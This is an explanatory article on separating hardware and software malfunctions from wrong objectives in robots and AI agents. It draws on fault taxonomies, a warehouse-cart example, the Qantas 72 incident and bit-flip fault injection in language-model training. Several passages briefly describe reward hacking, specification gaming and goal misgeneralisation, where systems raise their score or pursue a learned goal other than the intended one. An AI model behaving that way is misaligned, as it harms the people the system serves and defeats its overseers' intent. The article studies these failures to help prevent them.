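# Objective mismatch and malfunction in deployed AI and robotic systems

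## What separates a malfunction from a wrong objective?

Warehouse robots, driverless cars, drones, some medical machines and AI agents (models that complete tasks by acting through software tools) are autonomous systems, meaning they choose their own actions while they work. Sometimes they cause harm as an unintended consequence, an effect that neither their designers nor their operators wanted. The cause may be a malfunction, in which the hardware or software does not do what its designers specified, for example because a part broke or a programmer made a mistake. Harm can also come from a system whose parts all work, if the objective it pursues differs from what the people responsible for it wanted. This is called an objective mismatch. A bystander may be unable to tell which of the two occurred. Page, Bain and Mukhlish proposed a taxonomy of such failures in 2018, and others have followed.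 The two problems need very different repairs, since replacing a sensor does not correct a bad objective.

### The control loop

Control engineers draw an AI or robotic system as a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software turns the measurements into an estimate of the situation, a rule or a planner picks an action, and actuators (motors, brakes, valves) carry it out. The surroundings change and the sensors measure again. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) calls the estimate the "process model" and the part that picks the action the "control algorithm". His worked example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander.

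As the lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement shook them, and the touchdown sensors registered the shaking as contact with the ground. The stored estimate changed to "landed". The control algorithm then shut off the descent engines, which would have been correct on the ground, but the lander was still 40 metres up. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that engineers could expect these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because nobody meant the software to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. Leveson and Thomas conclude that no component failed.

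The loop's hardware includes the sensors and actuators, as well as the processor, memory and power supply that the software runs on. The software makes estimates and chooses actions, and the objective is whatever makes one action count as better than another. A simple controller has only rules, such as "brake if anything comes within 2 metres", so one has to infer its objective from them. A planner or a learning system tries to increase a number, which engineers call a score or a reward. AI agents use the same loop without physical sensors or actuators, since they read what their tools return and act by calling them again. Problems can also arise between the stages. A diagram in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* marks delayed feedback and missing outside information alongside faulty sensors and actuators.

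### Fault, error and failure

"Failure", "error" and "fault" are near synonyms in everyday English, but computer engineers distinguish them, mostly using definitions from a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an observable event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what people judge to be its cause.

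A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it and produces an error. Many errors have no effect because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. If an error reaches a component's output, that component fails, and its failure becomes an external fault for the next component. For example, a sensor's failure is an external fault for the planner that relies on it. Whether an event is called a failure or a fault therefore depends on where one draws the boundary.

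Other engineers order these terms differently. *Failures and Failure Classification* (Lundteigen and Rausand) uses the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary's definitions, in which a failure is the event and a fault is the broken state that follows it. A shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds fails when it exceeds that limit, and has a fault from then on. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows another standard, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. Anyone comparing accident reports has to check which definitions the investigators used. The order in Avizienis and colleagues (fault, then error, then failure) is the most convenient for tracing harm backwards through a control loop.

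They judge failure against a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, and not against the written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, if the specification described the function badly. They call this defect a specification fault and admit that failures can be "subjective and disputable". On this reading a wrong objective is also a fault, so the three words cannot by themselves separate a malfunction from an objective mismatch. One also has to ask whether the behaviour departed from the specification or from what people intended.

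### Random and systematic faults

*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, which defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some degradation of the hardware. Nobody can predict when a given unit will fail. But equipment contains many components that degrade at different speeds, so a large population of units fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate from records.

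A systematic failure has a deterministic link to some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it, so replacing the unit with an identical one doesn't help. Software faults are systematic because code does not wear out. Under the same conditions, it produces the same error with "a probability equal to 1", according to an ISO report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry. Hardware can also fail systematically. Avizienis and colleagues give the example of microprocessors, whose makers keep finding design defects and publishing lists of them long after the chips go on sale.

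In practice a software fault often looks random. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly reach for the same variable at the same moment. It may happen once in a million runs, and the operator sees a machine that misbehaves for no reason. Avizienis and colleagues think that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive" in this way, with triggers too intricate to reproduce on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand grant that if the trigger arrives at random, one can argue that the failure is random too. (Whether an AI agent's errors repeat or scatter between runs is a related question, which researchers put in terms of bias and variance.)

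The distinction still matters for planning backups and estimating failure rates. A spare sensor helps because two identical sensors seldom break in the same minute, but two computers with the same reproducible defect in their code fail together. According to IEC 61508, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that operators often record more failures than manufacturers' figures suggest. Those figures mainly cover random breakdowns of parts in their useful life, while operators' records also include worn-out parts and design faults. Khlaaf objects on similar grounds to using hardware reliability methods for machine learning, because those methods count independent breakdowns of parts, while the dangerous defects in a learned model come from its design and training.

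Under IEC 61508, human error in the safety requirements is one cause of systematic failure. A wrong objective belongs in the same category because it does not appear or disappear with wear, and the system goes wrong whenever the same circumstances recur.

### Three objectives

"The objective" of a system can mean what people want, what they wrote down, or what the system in fact optimises. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make a similar division using the example of a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug across the room within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is the formula the designer gives the system, which might reward keeping some distance from other objects and penalise slowness and setting the mug down in the wrong place. This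 formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, credits the terms "ideal" and "revealed" to DeepMind's safety blog and remarks that the gap between them also exists outside machine learning, and even outside software.

Separating a malfunction from a wrong objective requires identifying the objective that the system's choices serve, given its estimate of the situation. Observed behaviour is too broad a measure because it also reflects faults. A robot with a broken wrist drops mugs because of the fault, not because its objective is to break them. For a planner that maximises an explicit score, the objective is that score. If a system learned its behaviour in training, researchers cannot read its objective directly and have to infer it from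 what the system does across many situations.

What a system optimises can differ from what people want in two ways. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without producing the intended outcome. In this case, the written objective already differs from what people want. Google DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trains on a correct specification but learns a different goal, which it then pursues competently. Objective mismatch covers both, because it compares what people want with what the system optimises, regardless of where the difference arose.

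That definition is limited because it considers only the people responsible for the system. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe if it meets its intent, when safety engineers also ask what harm the intent itself may do to others. A firm that wants fast deliveries and accepts a few injuries has no objective mismatch with its robots, even though the robots are dangerous.

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning use "objective mismatch" in a narrower sense. In this field, an agent learns a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses the model to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that these two steps maximise different things. Training ignores reward and selects the model that maximises Σ log p(s′ | s, a), the summed log-probability of each next state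 s′ that followed a state s and an action a in the data. Planning then selects the actions with the highest expected total reward, Σ r(s, a).

To show how far prediction accuracy and reward can diverge, Lambert and colleagues took a model trained for cartpole, a standard test in which a controller balances a pole on a sliding base. They altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without hurting the prediction score. Reward fell from 176 to 98, and the prediction score rose slightly. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result shows that an accurate model can guide action poorly, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Their survey of 1,000 cartpole models is better evidence of frequency. On data from expert runs, better prediction tended to go with higher reward, but on data covering the whole range of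 states they found no clear trend. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews several proposed remedies, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still treats the problem as open. This mismatch is between two parts of one machine, and what people want enters only through the reward, which everyone takes as given.

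### One cart, three accidents

Suppose a warehouse cart normally travels at 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second each second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. Its designers programmed it to brake whenever its range sensor detects an object closer than 2 metres. If a worker steps out 1.5 metres ahead, a cart that is working properly stops half a metre short of the worker.

(a) The sensor is stuck at 5 metres, which is a hardware fault. The fault is dormant while the nearest object is 5 metres away. When the aisle is clear for 20 metres, the stored distance is wrong, which is an error, but it causes no harm. When the worker is 1.5 metres away, the stored distance is still 5 metres, so the brakes stay off and the cart hits the worker at full speed.

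(b) The sensor works and reports distance in feet, but a programmer treated its readings as metres. When the worker is 1.5 metres away, the reading is 4.9. The cart brakes only when the reading drops below 2, and by then the worker is 61 centimetres away. The cart needs a metre to stop, so it hits the worker at about 1.2 metres per second. Every cart with the same code would do the same.

(c) The sensor and the units are right, and the brakes come on the instant the worker appears. But here a planner sets the speed, using a score that counts deliveries and subtracts nothing for near misses. In trials, workers jumped out of the way of fast carts, so the score reflected only the extra deliveries. The planner therefore runs the cart at 3 metres per second, the most its motor allows, and from that speed the cart needs 2.25 metres to stop.

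The injured worker could not tell these three cases apart, but an investigator with the logs could. A stuck sensor records a constant 5. The unit error makes every stored distance in every run 3.28 times the true one. In the log of the cart with the badly designed score, every value is correct. The cases also differ in how they can be repaired. A new sensor of the same type fixes the first cart. Replacing parts does not fix the unit error, but correcting one line of code removes it from the whole fleet. Neither repair helps the third cart, because neither changes its score.

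Case (c) differs from a malfunction because an engineer who checked the code line by line against its specification would find nothing to correct. It could still be called a software fault, since the programmers should have put in a speed limit, and Avizienis and colleagues would call it a specification fault. The categories can also overlap. A misplaced minus sign in the scoring code is a software fault that gives the cart the wrong objective.

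### Where learned components blur the line

All of this assumes a specification to check the machine against. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption in a formula from requirements engineering: D, S ⊨ R. If the assumptions D about the surroundings hold and the machine meets its specification S, then the requirements R, which are what people want, will also hold. Carts (a) and (b) violate S. On the Mars Polar Lander, the fault was in D, which included the assumption that a touchdown signal meant the lander had reached the ground. Cart (c) meets its S, but that S was never enough to ensure R.

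Suppose the cart has a camera and a trained detector instead of the range sensor, and the detector misses a worker crouching in a dark jacket. The network computed exactly what its trained parameters determine, but there is no clear test of whether it did what its designers specified. No designer wrote down what a crouching person looks like in pixels, and designers use learning for this job largely because nobody can. Bennaceur and colleagues call complete specification in advance "unrealistic" for such systems.

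Their own experiment shows how much the distinction depends on judgement. They linked a learned pedestrian detector to a conventional braking controller in a driving simulator and searched for scenes in which the car failed to brake properly. They found some with small children, some with people crossing from left to right, and some in bad weather. They then had to decide which of these counted against the system. They treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work) was defined too broadly. Failures inside the domain count against the system. Even then, the engineers may retrain the detector, revise the requirement or narrow the domain, and each choice implies a different explanation for the same failure.

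Standards bodies have responded by adding a category. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, covers risk that arises "even without system failure", as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) summarises it, for instance from a perception system's limited performance. It separates these "functional insufficiencies" from the faults covered by ISO 26262, the older vehicle standard. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the separation because engineers must now keep two sets of documents consistent. Other papers apply existing terms more broadly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, with one box labelled as a "malfunction" of a learned sign detector. The text explains that the box stands for insufficient performance, not a random hardware failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring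 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tries to sort the failures of learned models into the fault classes of Avizienis and colleagues, but this is difficult because most faults do not correspond to any recognisable kind of input image.

Designers can still specify a maximum miss rate, such as one worker in some large number, under stated lighting and at stated distances. A detector that does worse has malfunctioned in a sense anyone can check. But the rate doesn't determine whether missing the one worker in the dark jacket was a malfunction, because a detector can meet it and still miss some workers.

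## How have Page et al. and others classified these failures?

Page, Bain and Mukhlish (2018) presented a six-page paper, *The Risks of Low Level Narrow Artificial Intelligence*, at an IEEE conference on robot safety in Shenyang. Narrow AI is built for a particular kind of task, as in a warehouse cart, unlike a hypothetical AI with general, human-like abilities. The paper's bibliographic record has no abstract and does not list its categories, so the record alone is not enough to compare them with other schemes. Several other schemes have public categories, and the oldest of these is a 1994 list of computer risks. The schemes differ mainly in whether they sort by the cause of an accident, the stage at which someone made the mistake, how far anyone was to blame, or what harm followed.

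### Lists of causes

Neumann published the 1994 list in *Computer-Related Risks*, and Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) reprint it in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*. The list has ten sources of trouble. Five are mistakes people make while building a system, in the analysis, requirements, design, hardware (such as a flawed chip) or code. The other five are operator errors, deliberate misuse, equipment breakdowns, natural causes and faulty maintenance. Neumann lists flawed chips separately from equipment breakdowns, which is close to the distinction between systematic and random hardware failures.

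The list mixes causes with stages of work, so a sensor that a technician damages during an upgrade belongs under two entries. It also has no obvious place for goal misgeneralisation, because the written specification is correct in those cases. Scott and Yampolskiy found the list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others.

*Unethical Research* (2016), by Pistono and Yampolskiy, gives a much shorter list. They write that unintended harm most often comes from a mistake in "design, programming, goal assignment" or from environmental factors "such as failure of hardware". This list separates broken parts, coding mistakes and wrong objectives. Classing hardware failure as environmental is odd for robots, though, because a robot's motors and sensors are part of the robot.

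*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, is a "landmark paper" according to Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), who summarise it in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. It names five problems:

- negative side effects, or damage to things the objective ignores, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase
- reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the job
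- scalable oversight, which is hard because people cannot check every action
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without trying anything disastrous, such as driving off a cliff
- distributional change, when conditions differ from those in training

All five can occur in a machine with working hardware and correct code. The list helps diagnose how an objective or training process went wrong, but it has no category for a broken sensor.

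Later AI safety research has much the same gap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers and sorts the risks they address into eight types. The largest, noise and outliers in data, covers 110 papers. None of the eight is hardware failure. This is partly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers that mention safety, robustness or alignment and excluded those not mainly about AI, so a paper on the reliability of electronics would not have qualified. Only seven of the papers mainly tested systems in the real world, where parts wear out.

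Their classification also divides wrong objectives among three types. Goals that conflict with human preferences come under "lack of control enforcement", misunderstood requirements come under "system misspecification", and some badly specified rewards come under "unsafe exploration". Counting the papers on objective mismatch would therefore require going through all three.

### Stage, blame and consequence

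Scott and Yampolskiy leave hardware out of their own scheme, calling it "increasingly irrelevant as software becomes more platform-independent and mobile". This is a fair point about a phone app but a poor one about a robot, which depends on physical parts such as brakes even though its software may be portable. They also don't apply the exclusion consistently, since one of their examples is a design flaw in Intel chips.

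They classify each failure on four dimensions. The consequences may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may fall on individuals, companies or communities. Agency, meaning how far people intended the failure, can be accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. A failure is negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. Preventability runs from trivial to impossible. The last dimension is the stage of the product's life at which the failure entered, from concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning.

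An investigator can assign more than one code on a dimension. For example, Scott and Yampolskiy trace the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to design, development and operation. They classify the overdoses as negligent and preventable with some difficulty.

But the codes do not record what went wrong. Scott and Yampolskiy mention Starbucks software that planned shifts around hour-by-hour business needs and left workers with erratic schedules, which looks like an objective mismatch. They also mention a robot that impaled a factory worker in China on steel spikes, which a newspaper blamed on a malfunction in its headline. They code both incidents as negligent, trivially preventable and arising in design. The codes differ only for consequences, so an engineer could not use them to decide whether to rewrite an objective or repair a robot.

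The stage codes are uncertain too. A typing mistake made a computer opponent in a game far too easy to beat, and Scott and Yampolskiy assign this failure to the testing stage. The programmer presumably made the mistake while writing the code, and somebody should have caught it during testing. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that their ratings of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

Scott and Yampolskiy quote a generalisation that Yampolskiy drew from a list of past failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016): "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." One of the predictions that follow is that a robot explorer on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. The rule suits malfunctions well, but whether it covers a wrong objective depends on how X is defined. A delivery cart that speeds through a warehouse and hits someone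 has failed at X only if X includes not hurting anyone.

### Properties of the system instead of causes

Williams and Yampolskiy doubt that looking for a root cause is the best way to prevent accidents. They draw on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others. In a "normal accident", operators cannot make sense of events as they happen. Adding AI to such a system tends to make it harder to understand, so Williams and Yampolskiy assess the whole system before anything goes wrong.

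They begin by choosing a "target", something the AI controls, such as a robot's movement. For that target, they estimate how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how much of the system's state people can see, how often anyone checks it, and how easily people could correct a problem. To estimate the worst possible damage, they imagine a hostile person in control of the AI. They then use one table to convert coupling and complexity into a risk of accidents. With another, they use the system's energy and the "knowledge gap", which is how far a technology's use has outpaced people's understanding of it, to estimate how severe an accident would be and how far from the machine its victims might be.

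One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. They estimated the worst damage at about $200, rated the accident risk as medium, and expected any harm to be small and confined to the household. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that did more harm than they had thought possible when it became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

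So the method can still miss a hazard, though its advantage is that nobody needs to predict which part will fail. It is less useful after an accident, because Williams and Yampolskiy give the same advice whether the danger comes from a worn sensor, a bug or a bad objective: use conventional, non-AI safeguards and human oversight wherever the possible damage is high. Their energy scale is also of little use in a warehouse, because it counts battery-operated devices as low-energy, which would include a cart heavy enough to break someone's leg.

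### Combining 74 frameworks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the competing schemes together in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database they still update. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They classify these risks both by cause and by domain.

The causal taxonomy classifies risks by who or what caused them (humans, AI or "other"), whether they were intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. "Intentional" here has the unusual meaning of an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a firm that accepts a few injuries for the sake of fast deliveries causes them intentionally, even if it would rather have none.

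Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks they coded to AI and 38% to humans. These are shares of the risks named in frameworks, not of accidents, and their database does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

The domain taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues has seven areas, including "AI system safety, failures & limitations". This area has separate subdomains for an AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and for an AI that lacks capability or robustness. Slattery and colleagues note that people may introduce conflicting goals during design, for example through reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. None of the taxonomy's 24 subdomains covers parts that break, and their descriptions mention hardware only as a target of attack or a source of environmental harm. One reason may be that Slattery and colleagues excluded taxonomies specific to one sector, and a taxonomy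 for a sector such as robotics would probably cover motors and sensors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses even broader categories. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and says that a risk can belong to more than one category. Malfunctions include any case in which an AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, so many objective mismatches qualify.

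### Three carts under eight schemes

The table compares the schemes by applying each one's definitions to the three warehouse carts. Cart (a) has a stuck range sensor, cart (b) reads feet as metres, and cart (c) chooses its speed using a score that ignores near misses. Some of the table's entries are debatable.

| Scheme | Sorts by | (a) Stuck sensor | (b) Unit error | (c) Bad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
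| Neumann | Source of the problem | Equipment malfunction | Program bug | Requirements mistake |
| *Unethical Research* | Cause | Hardware failure | Programming | Goal assignment |
| Amodei and colleagues | Research problem | No category | No category | Negative side effects |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Consequence, agency, preventability, stage | Out of scope | Physical injury, negligent, trivially preventable, development | Physical injury, negligent, trivially preventable, design |
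| Williams and Yampolskiy | System properties | Shared profile, no goal-seeking | Shared profile, no goal-seeking | Shared profile, basic goal-seeking |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Entity, intent, timing | Other, unintentional, after deployment | Human, unintentional, timing unclear | Human or AI, unintentional, timing unclear |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Kind of hazard | Lack of robustness | Lack of robustness | Conflicting goals |
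| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Broad mechanism | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |

The classifications differ most on the stuck sensor. Neumann has a category for it, as do Pistono and Yampolskiy. Amodei and colleagues have none, and Scott and Yampolskiy exclude it. The causal taxonomy puts it under "other" because no human or AI decision made the sensor stick.

With the bad score, it is hard to decide whose act caused the injury. Engineers wrote the score, but the planner selected 3 metres per second, so the entity could be human or AI. The timing is also ambiguous, since the mistake came before deployment and the collision after it. The domain taxonomy fits awkwardly too, because the subdomain's full name refers to an AI "pursuing its own goals", and this cart's only goal is the one its engineers gave it.

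The categories in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI hazards at work, also fit cart (c) poorly. The review lists machines that malfunction, run outside their intended parameters, generate false information or interact unpredictably with workers. Carts (a) and (b) malfunction, but cart (c) stays within the speed its motor allows and does exactly what its score rewards. The only category that might fit it is unpredictable interaction, and a worker who had watched the cart for a week could probably have predicted the collision.

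Only the two lists of causes put each cart in a different category that also suggests a repair. Scott and Yampolskiy also separate (b) from (c), but only by the stage at which someone made the mistake. Most of the other schemes serve different purposes, so this doesn't make them wrong. For example, Slattery and colleagues want to compare frameworks, and Williams and Yampolskiy want to judge a system before deployment.

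Lawyers have a different purpose, which is to decide who should pay for harm. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Lior for cases such as a security robot injuring a child in a shopping mall. Lior would assign liability to whoever created a disproportionate risk compared with the victim, and would identify that party by mapping the connections between everyone involved. A court that used this test might reach the same verdict for all three carts without learning which fault was to blame.

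### Does one cause per accident mislead?

Perrow's theory suggests an objection to every list of causes. If accidents come from interactions between parts, naming one part as the cause misdescribes them. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, two pressure gauges gave conflicting information and confused the operators. Classifying the accident as either "equipment malfunction" or "operator's mistake" would leave out part of what happened.

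Williams and Yampolskiy also describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts are efficient. The safety margins that the designers counted on may be gone long before an accident, and checking for broken parts would not reveal the loss.

Slattery and colleagues partly accept the objection. Their causal taxonomy allows only one answer to each of its three questions, and they say this is a simplification, because many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. They coded about a fifth of the risks as "other" on the question of who or what was responsible, because the source was ambiguous or described an interaction.

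Still, the objection has limits. Williams and Yampolskiy themselves distinguish normal accidents from "more common component failure accidents", and a single label may be enough for the latter. In practice, whoever repairs the machine also needs to know the separate causes. Steimers and Schneider (2022), who work on occupational safety, designed the taxonomy in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* to help engineers identify each source of risk and choose measures tailored to it.

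Suppose one cart has both the stuck sensor and the bad score. A worker steps out 1.5 metres ahead, and the cart hits the worker at 3 metres per second without braking. If an investigator classifies this as a hardware fault and replaces only the sensor, the next time the cart will brake at once but still hit the worker at about 1.7 metres per second, because it was going too fast to stop. If the investigator instead classifies it as a wrong objective and corrects only the score, the cart will travel at its normal 2 metres per second and hit the worker at that speed, because the sensor is still stuck. The cart needs both repairs to stop in time.

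The example supports the objection, since acting on either label alone would have led to another injury. It also supports the reply, because "a complex interaction between components" would describe the accident accurately but would not identify the two repairs needed, replacing the sensor and rewriting the score. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar argument about extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they argue that different kinds of failure can interact without sharing causes or safeguards, and that the interaction is no reason to merge them into one.

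The objection is a good argument against forms that allow only one entry, but a weak argument against keeping the causes separate, because investigators can record several, as Scott and Yampolskiy did with the stages of the Therac-25 accidents. Neumann and Parker's older classification of computer misuse looks like a tree with one branch for each case, but Scott and Yampolskiy call it a system of descriptors rather than a taxonomy, because one incident can involve several of the techniques it lists.

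It is less clear whether two investigators would choose the same descriptors. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people independently code every risk, and they have not tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks the same way. Scott and Yampolskiy's doubts about their own ratings also suggest that investigators might disagree. Investigators should find it easier to agree on a stuck sensor, which leaves a constant reading in the log, than on whether an engineer could have foreseen that a score would make a cart drive too fast.

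## How does a hardware fault become wrong behaviour?

The effect of a hardware fault on a machine's behaviour depends largely on where in the control loop the fault occurs. When a sensor fails, correct software acts on false information about the surroundings. A fault in a processor or memory chip can corrupt any number the software uses, including those in its rules. If an actuator fails, the machine may move wrongly even though every measurement and decision is right.

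### Sensors that stick, drift or go blind

A stuck range sensor, like the one on the warehouse cart, is easy to spot in the log. Drift is harder to spot. Suppose the cart's sensor instead overstates distances by an extra centimetre each day. The cart brakes at a reading of 2 metres and needs 1 metre to stop, so at first it stops a metre short of a pallet. After 50 days it stops half a metre short, and after 100 days it touches the pallet. Every reading in the log looks plausible. The only warning is that the cart stops closer and closer to the pallet, and there may be nobody measuring that distance.

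When a cart's distance sensor fails and returns no reading, the cart's behaviour depends on how the programmers handled missing readings. If the software treats "no echo" as "nothing in range", the cart drives on at full speed and can hit something in its path. If the software treats a missing reading as a distance of zero, the cart stops and blocks the aisle, which can cause a delay.

Designers often fit spare sensors, but the software still has to combine their readings sensibly. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas flight 72, describes a case where it did not. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three units that each supplied the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls. The flight control computers compared the three values and normally used the average of those from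 units 1 and 2. If either of those values differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

On 7 October 2008, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, and marking them as valid. The computers could filter out a single spike, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so they commanded the nose down as they would for a real stall. The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

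The other two units worked normally. The ATSB concluded that unit 1's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude could be labelled as an angle, for example, but it never found out why. Investigators judged a software bug, heat, vibration and radio interference all unlikely, and they had too little evidence to tell whether an atmospheric particle had struck a chip. The unit worked normally after being switched off and on again. Engineers knew of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation, so the unit met its reliability specification.

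The flight computers received faulty sensor data, probably because of a problem in a processor inside the sensor unit. This led to wrong behaviour only because the computers' software also had a weakness, and the ATSB blames the combination. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

In 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, indicated that the nose was too high, so an automatic system pushed the nose down (Wise, 2026, *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*). The pilots fought the system without understanding the cause. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

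### What one flipped bit can do

Processors and memory chips store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A stray particle, an ageing component or a manufacturing defect can flip a bit, and the size of the resulting error depends on which bit flipped.

Computers usually store numbers with fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. In the 32-bit version, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent and 23 give a fraction. If s, e and f are those three fields read as whole numbers, the stored value is

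(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2^23)

with a few special cases when e is 0 or 255. For 0.5, the sign and fraction are 0 and e is 126, because 2^(−1) is 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top bit adds 128, which makes e 254 and the value 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead changes 0.5 by about 6 × 10^−8.

Flipping a single bit of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, can produce 32 different results, only one of which is enormous. Another flip doubles the number to 1, and a third changes its sign to give −0.5. The six remaining exponent flips shrink it to values between 0.125 and almost zero. The other 23 flips affect the fraction, and 17 of those change the value by less than 1%.

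Flipping the top exponent bit of a number that is at least 1 but less than 2 gives infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a special value for undefined results. NaN spreads because any sum or product that includes it is also NaN. Numbers of 2 or more already have a 1 in the top exponent bit, so the flip shrinks them to almost zero.

The effect of a fault also depends on how long the software keeps the wrong number. In the cart example, suppose a worker is 1.5 metres away and a particle flips the top exponent bit of the stored distance, turning it into NaN. The software checks whether the distance is less than 2. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is not less than 2, so the brakes stay off. But if the sensor takes 50 readings a second, a correct reading replaces the bad one after a fiftieth of a second. By then the cart has moved 4 centimetres, and it had half a metre to spare.

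If the flip hits the top exponent bit of the 2-metre threshold, the threshold becomes exactly 0, because that bit is the only 1 in the stored form of 2.0. No distance is less than 0, so the cart will not brake for anyone until somebody restarts it and the program reloads the threshold. An inspector who tested the cart after the restart would find nothing wrong with its sensor, code or memory.

### Flipping bits on purpose

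Real bit flips are too rare and unpredictable to study easily, so engineers deliberately introduce faults into a system to see how it behaves, a method called fault injection. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes Li and colleagues as among the first to study such errors in accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks. In 2017, they showed that a network's sensitivity to these errors depends on its architecture, the number format and the position of the flipped bit.

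Neural networks tolerate most bit flips because each value inside a network is typically a sum of many products, and a small change to one product hardly changes the sum. But a term of 10^38 swamps all the others. Most numbers in a network are small, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit makes them huge.

Altenbernd and colleagues measured how hardware faults affect language models in training. They used software that intercepts instructions on a graphics processor (GPU), flips a chosen bit in one input of a matrix multiplication, and restores the bit afterwards. In their first experiment, they repeatedly trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps, flipping a different bit position in each run. Faults occurred at random in one training step out of ten. They fixed the random seed, so any difference from a fault-free run came from the injected faults.

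The model used a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping any of the top three exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"). Flipping either of the next two raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by more than normal variation would explain. Flipping any of the three lowest exponent bits, the sign bit or the fraction bits had no measurable effect on the loss. A drawback of the format is that half of its bits belong to the exponent, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format, so a flip at a random position is twice as likely to land there.

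The effect of a fault also depended on where in a training step it occurred. Each step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient used to adjust the model's parameters. Faults in the forward pass rarely affected the final loss. Some faults in the backward pass raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10^19, and occasionally to infinity. The training software scaled oversized gradients down to a fixed length, as is common, but this limits the size of a bad step without correcting its direction.

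Every run with faults ended with different parameters from the matching fault-free run, even when its loss was normal. Altenbernd and colleagues call their experiments stress tests because they injected faults far more often than large training runs report them. The results therefore show which bit flips are dangerous, but not how many dangerous flips to expect.

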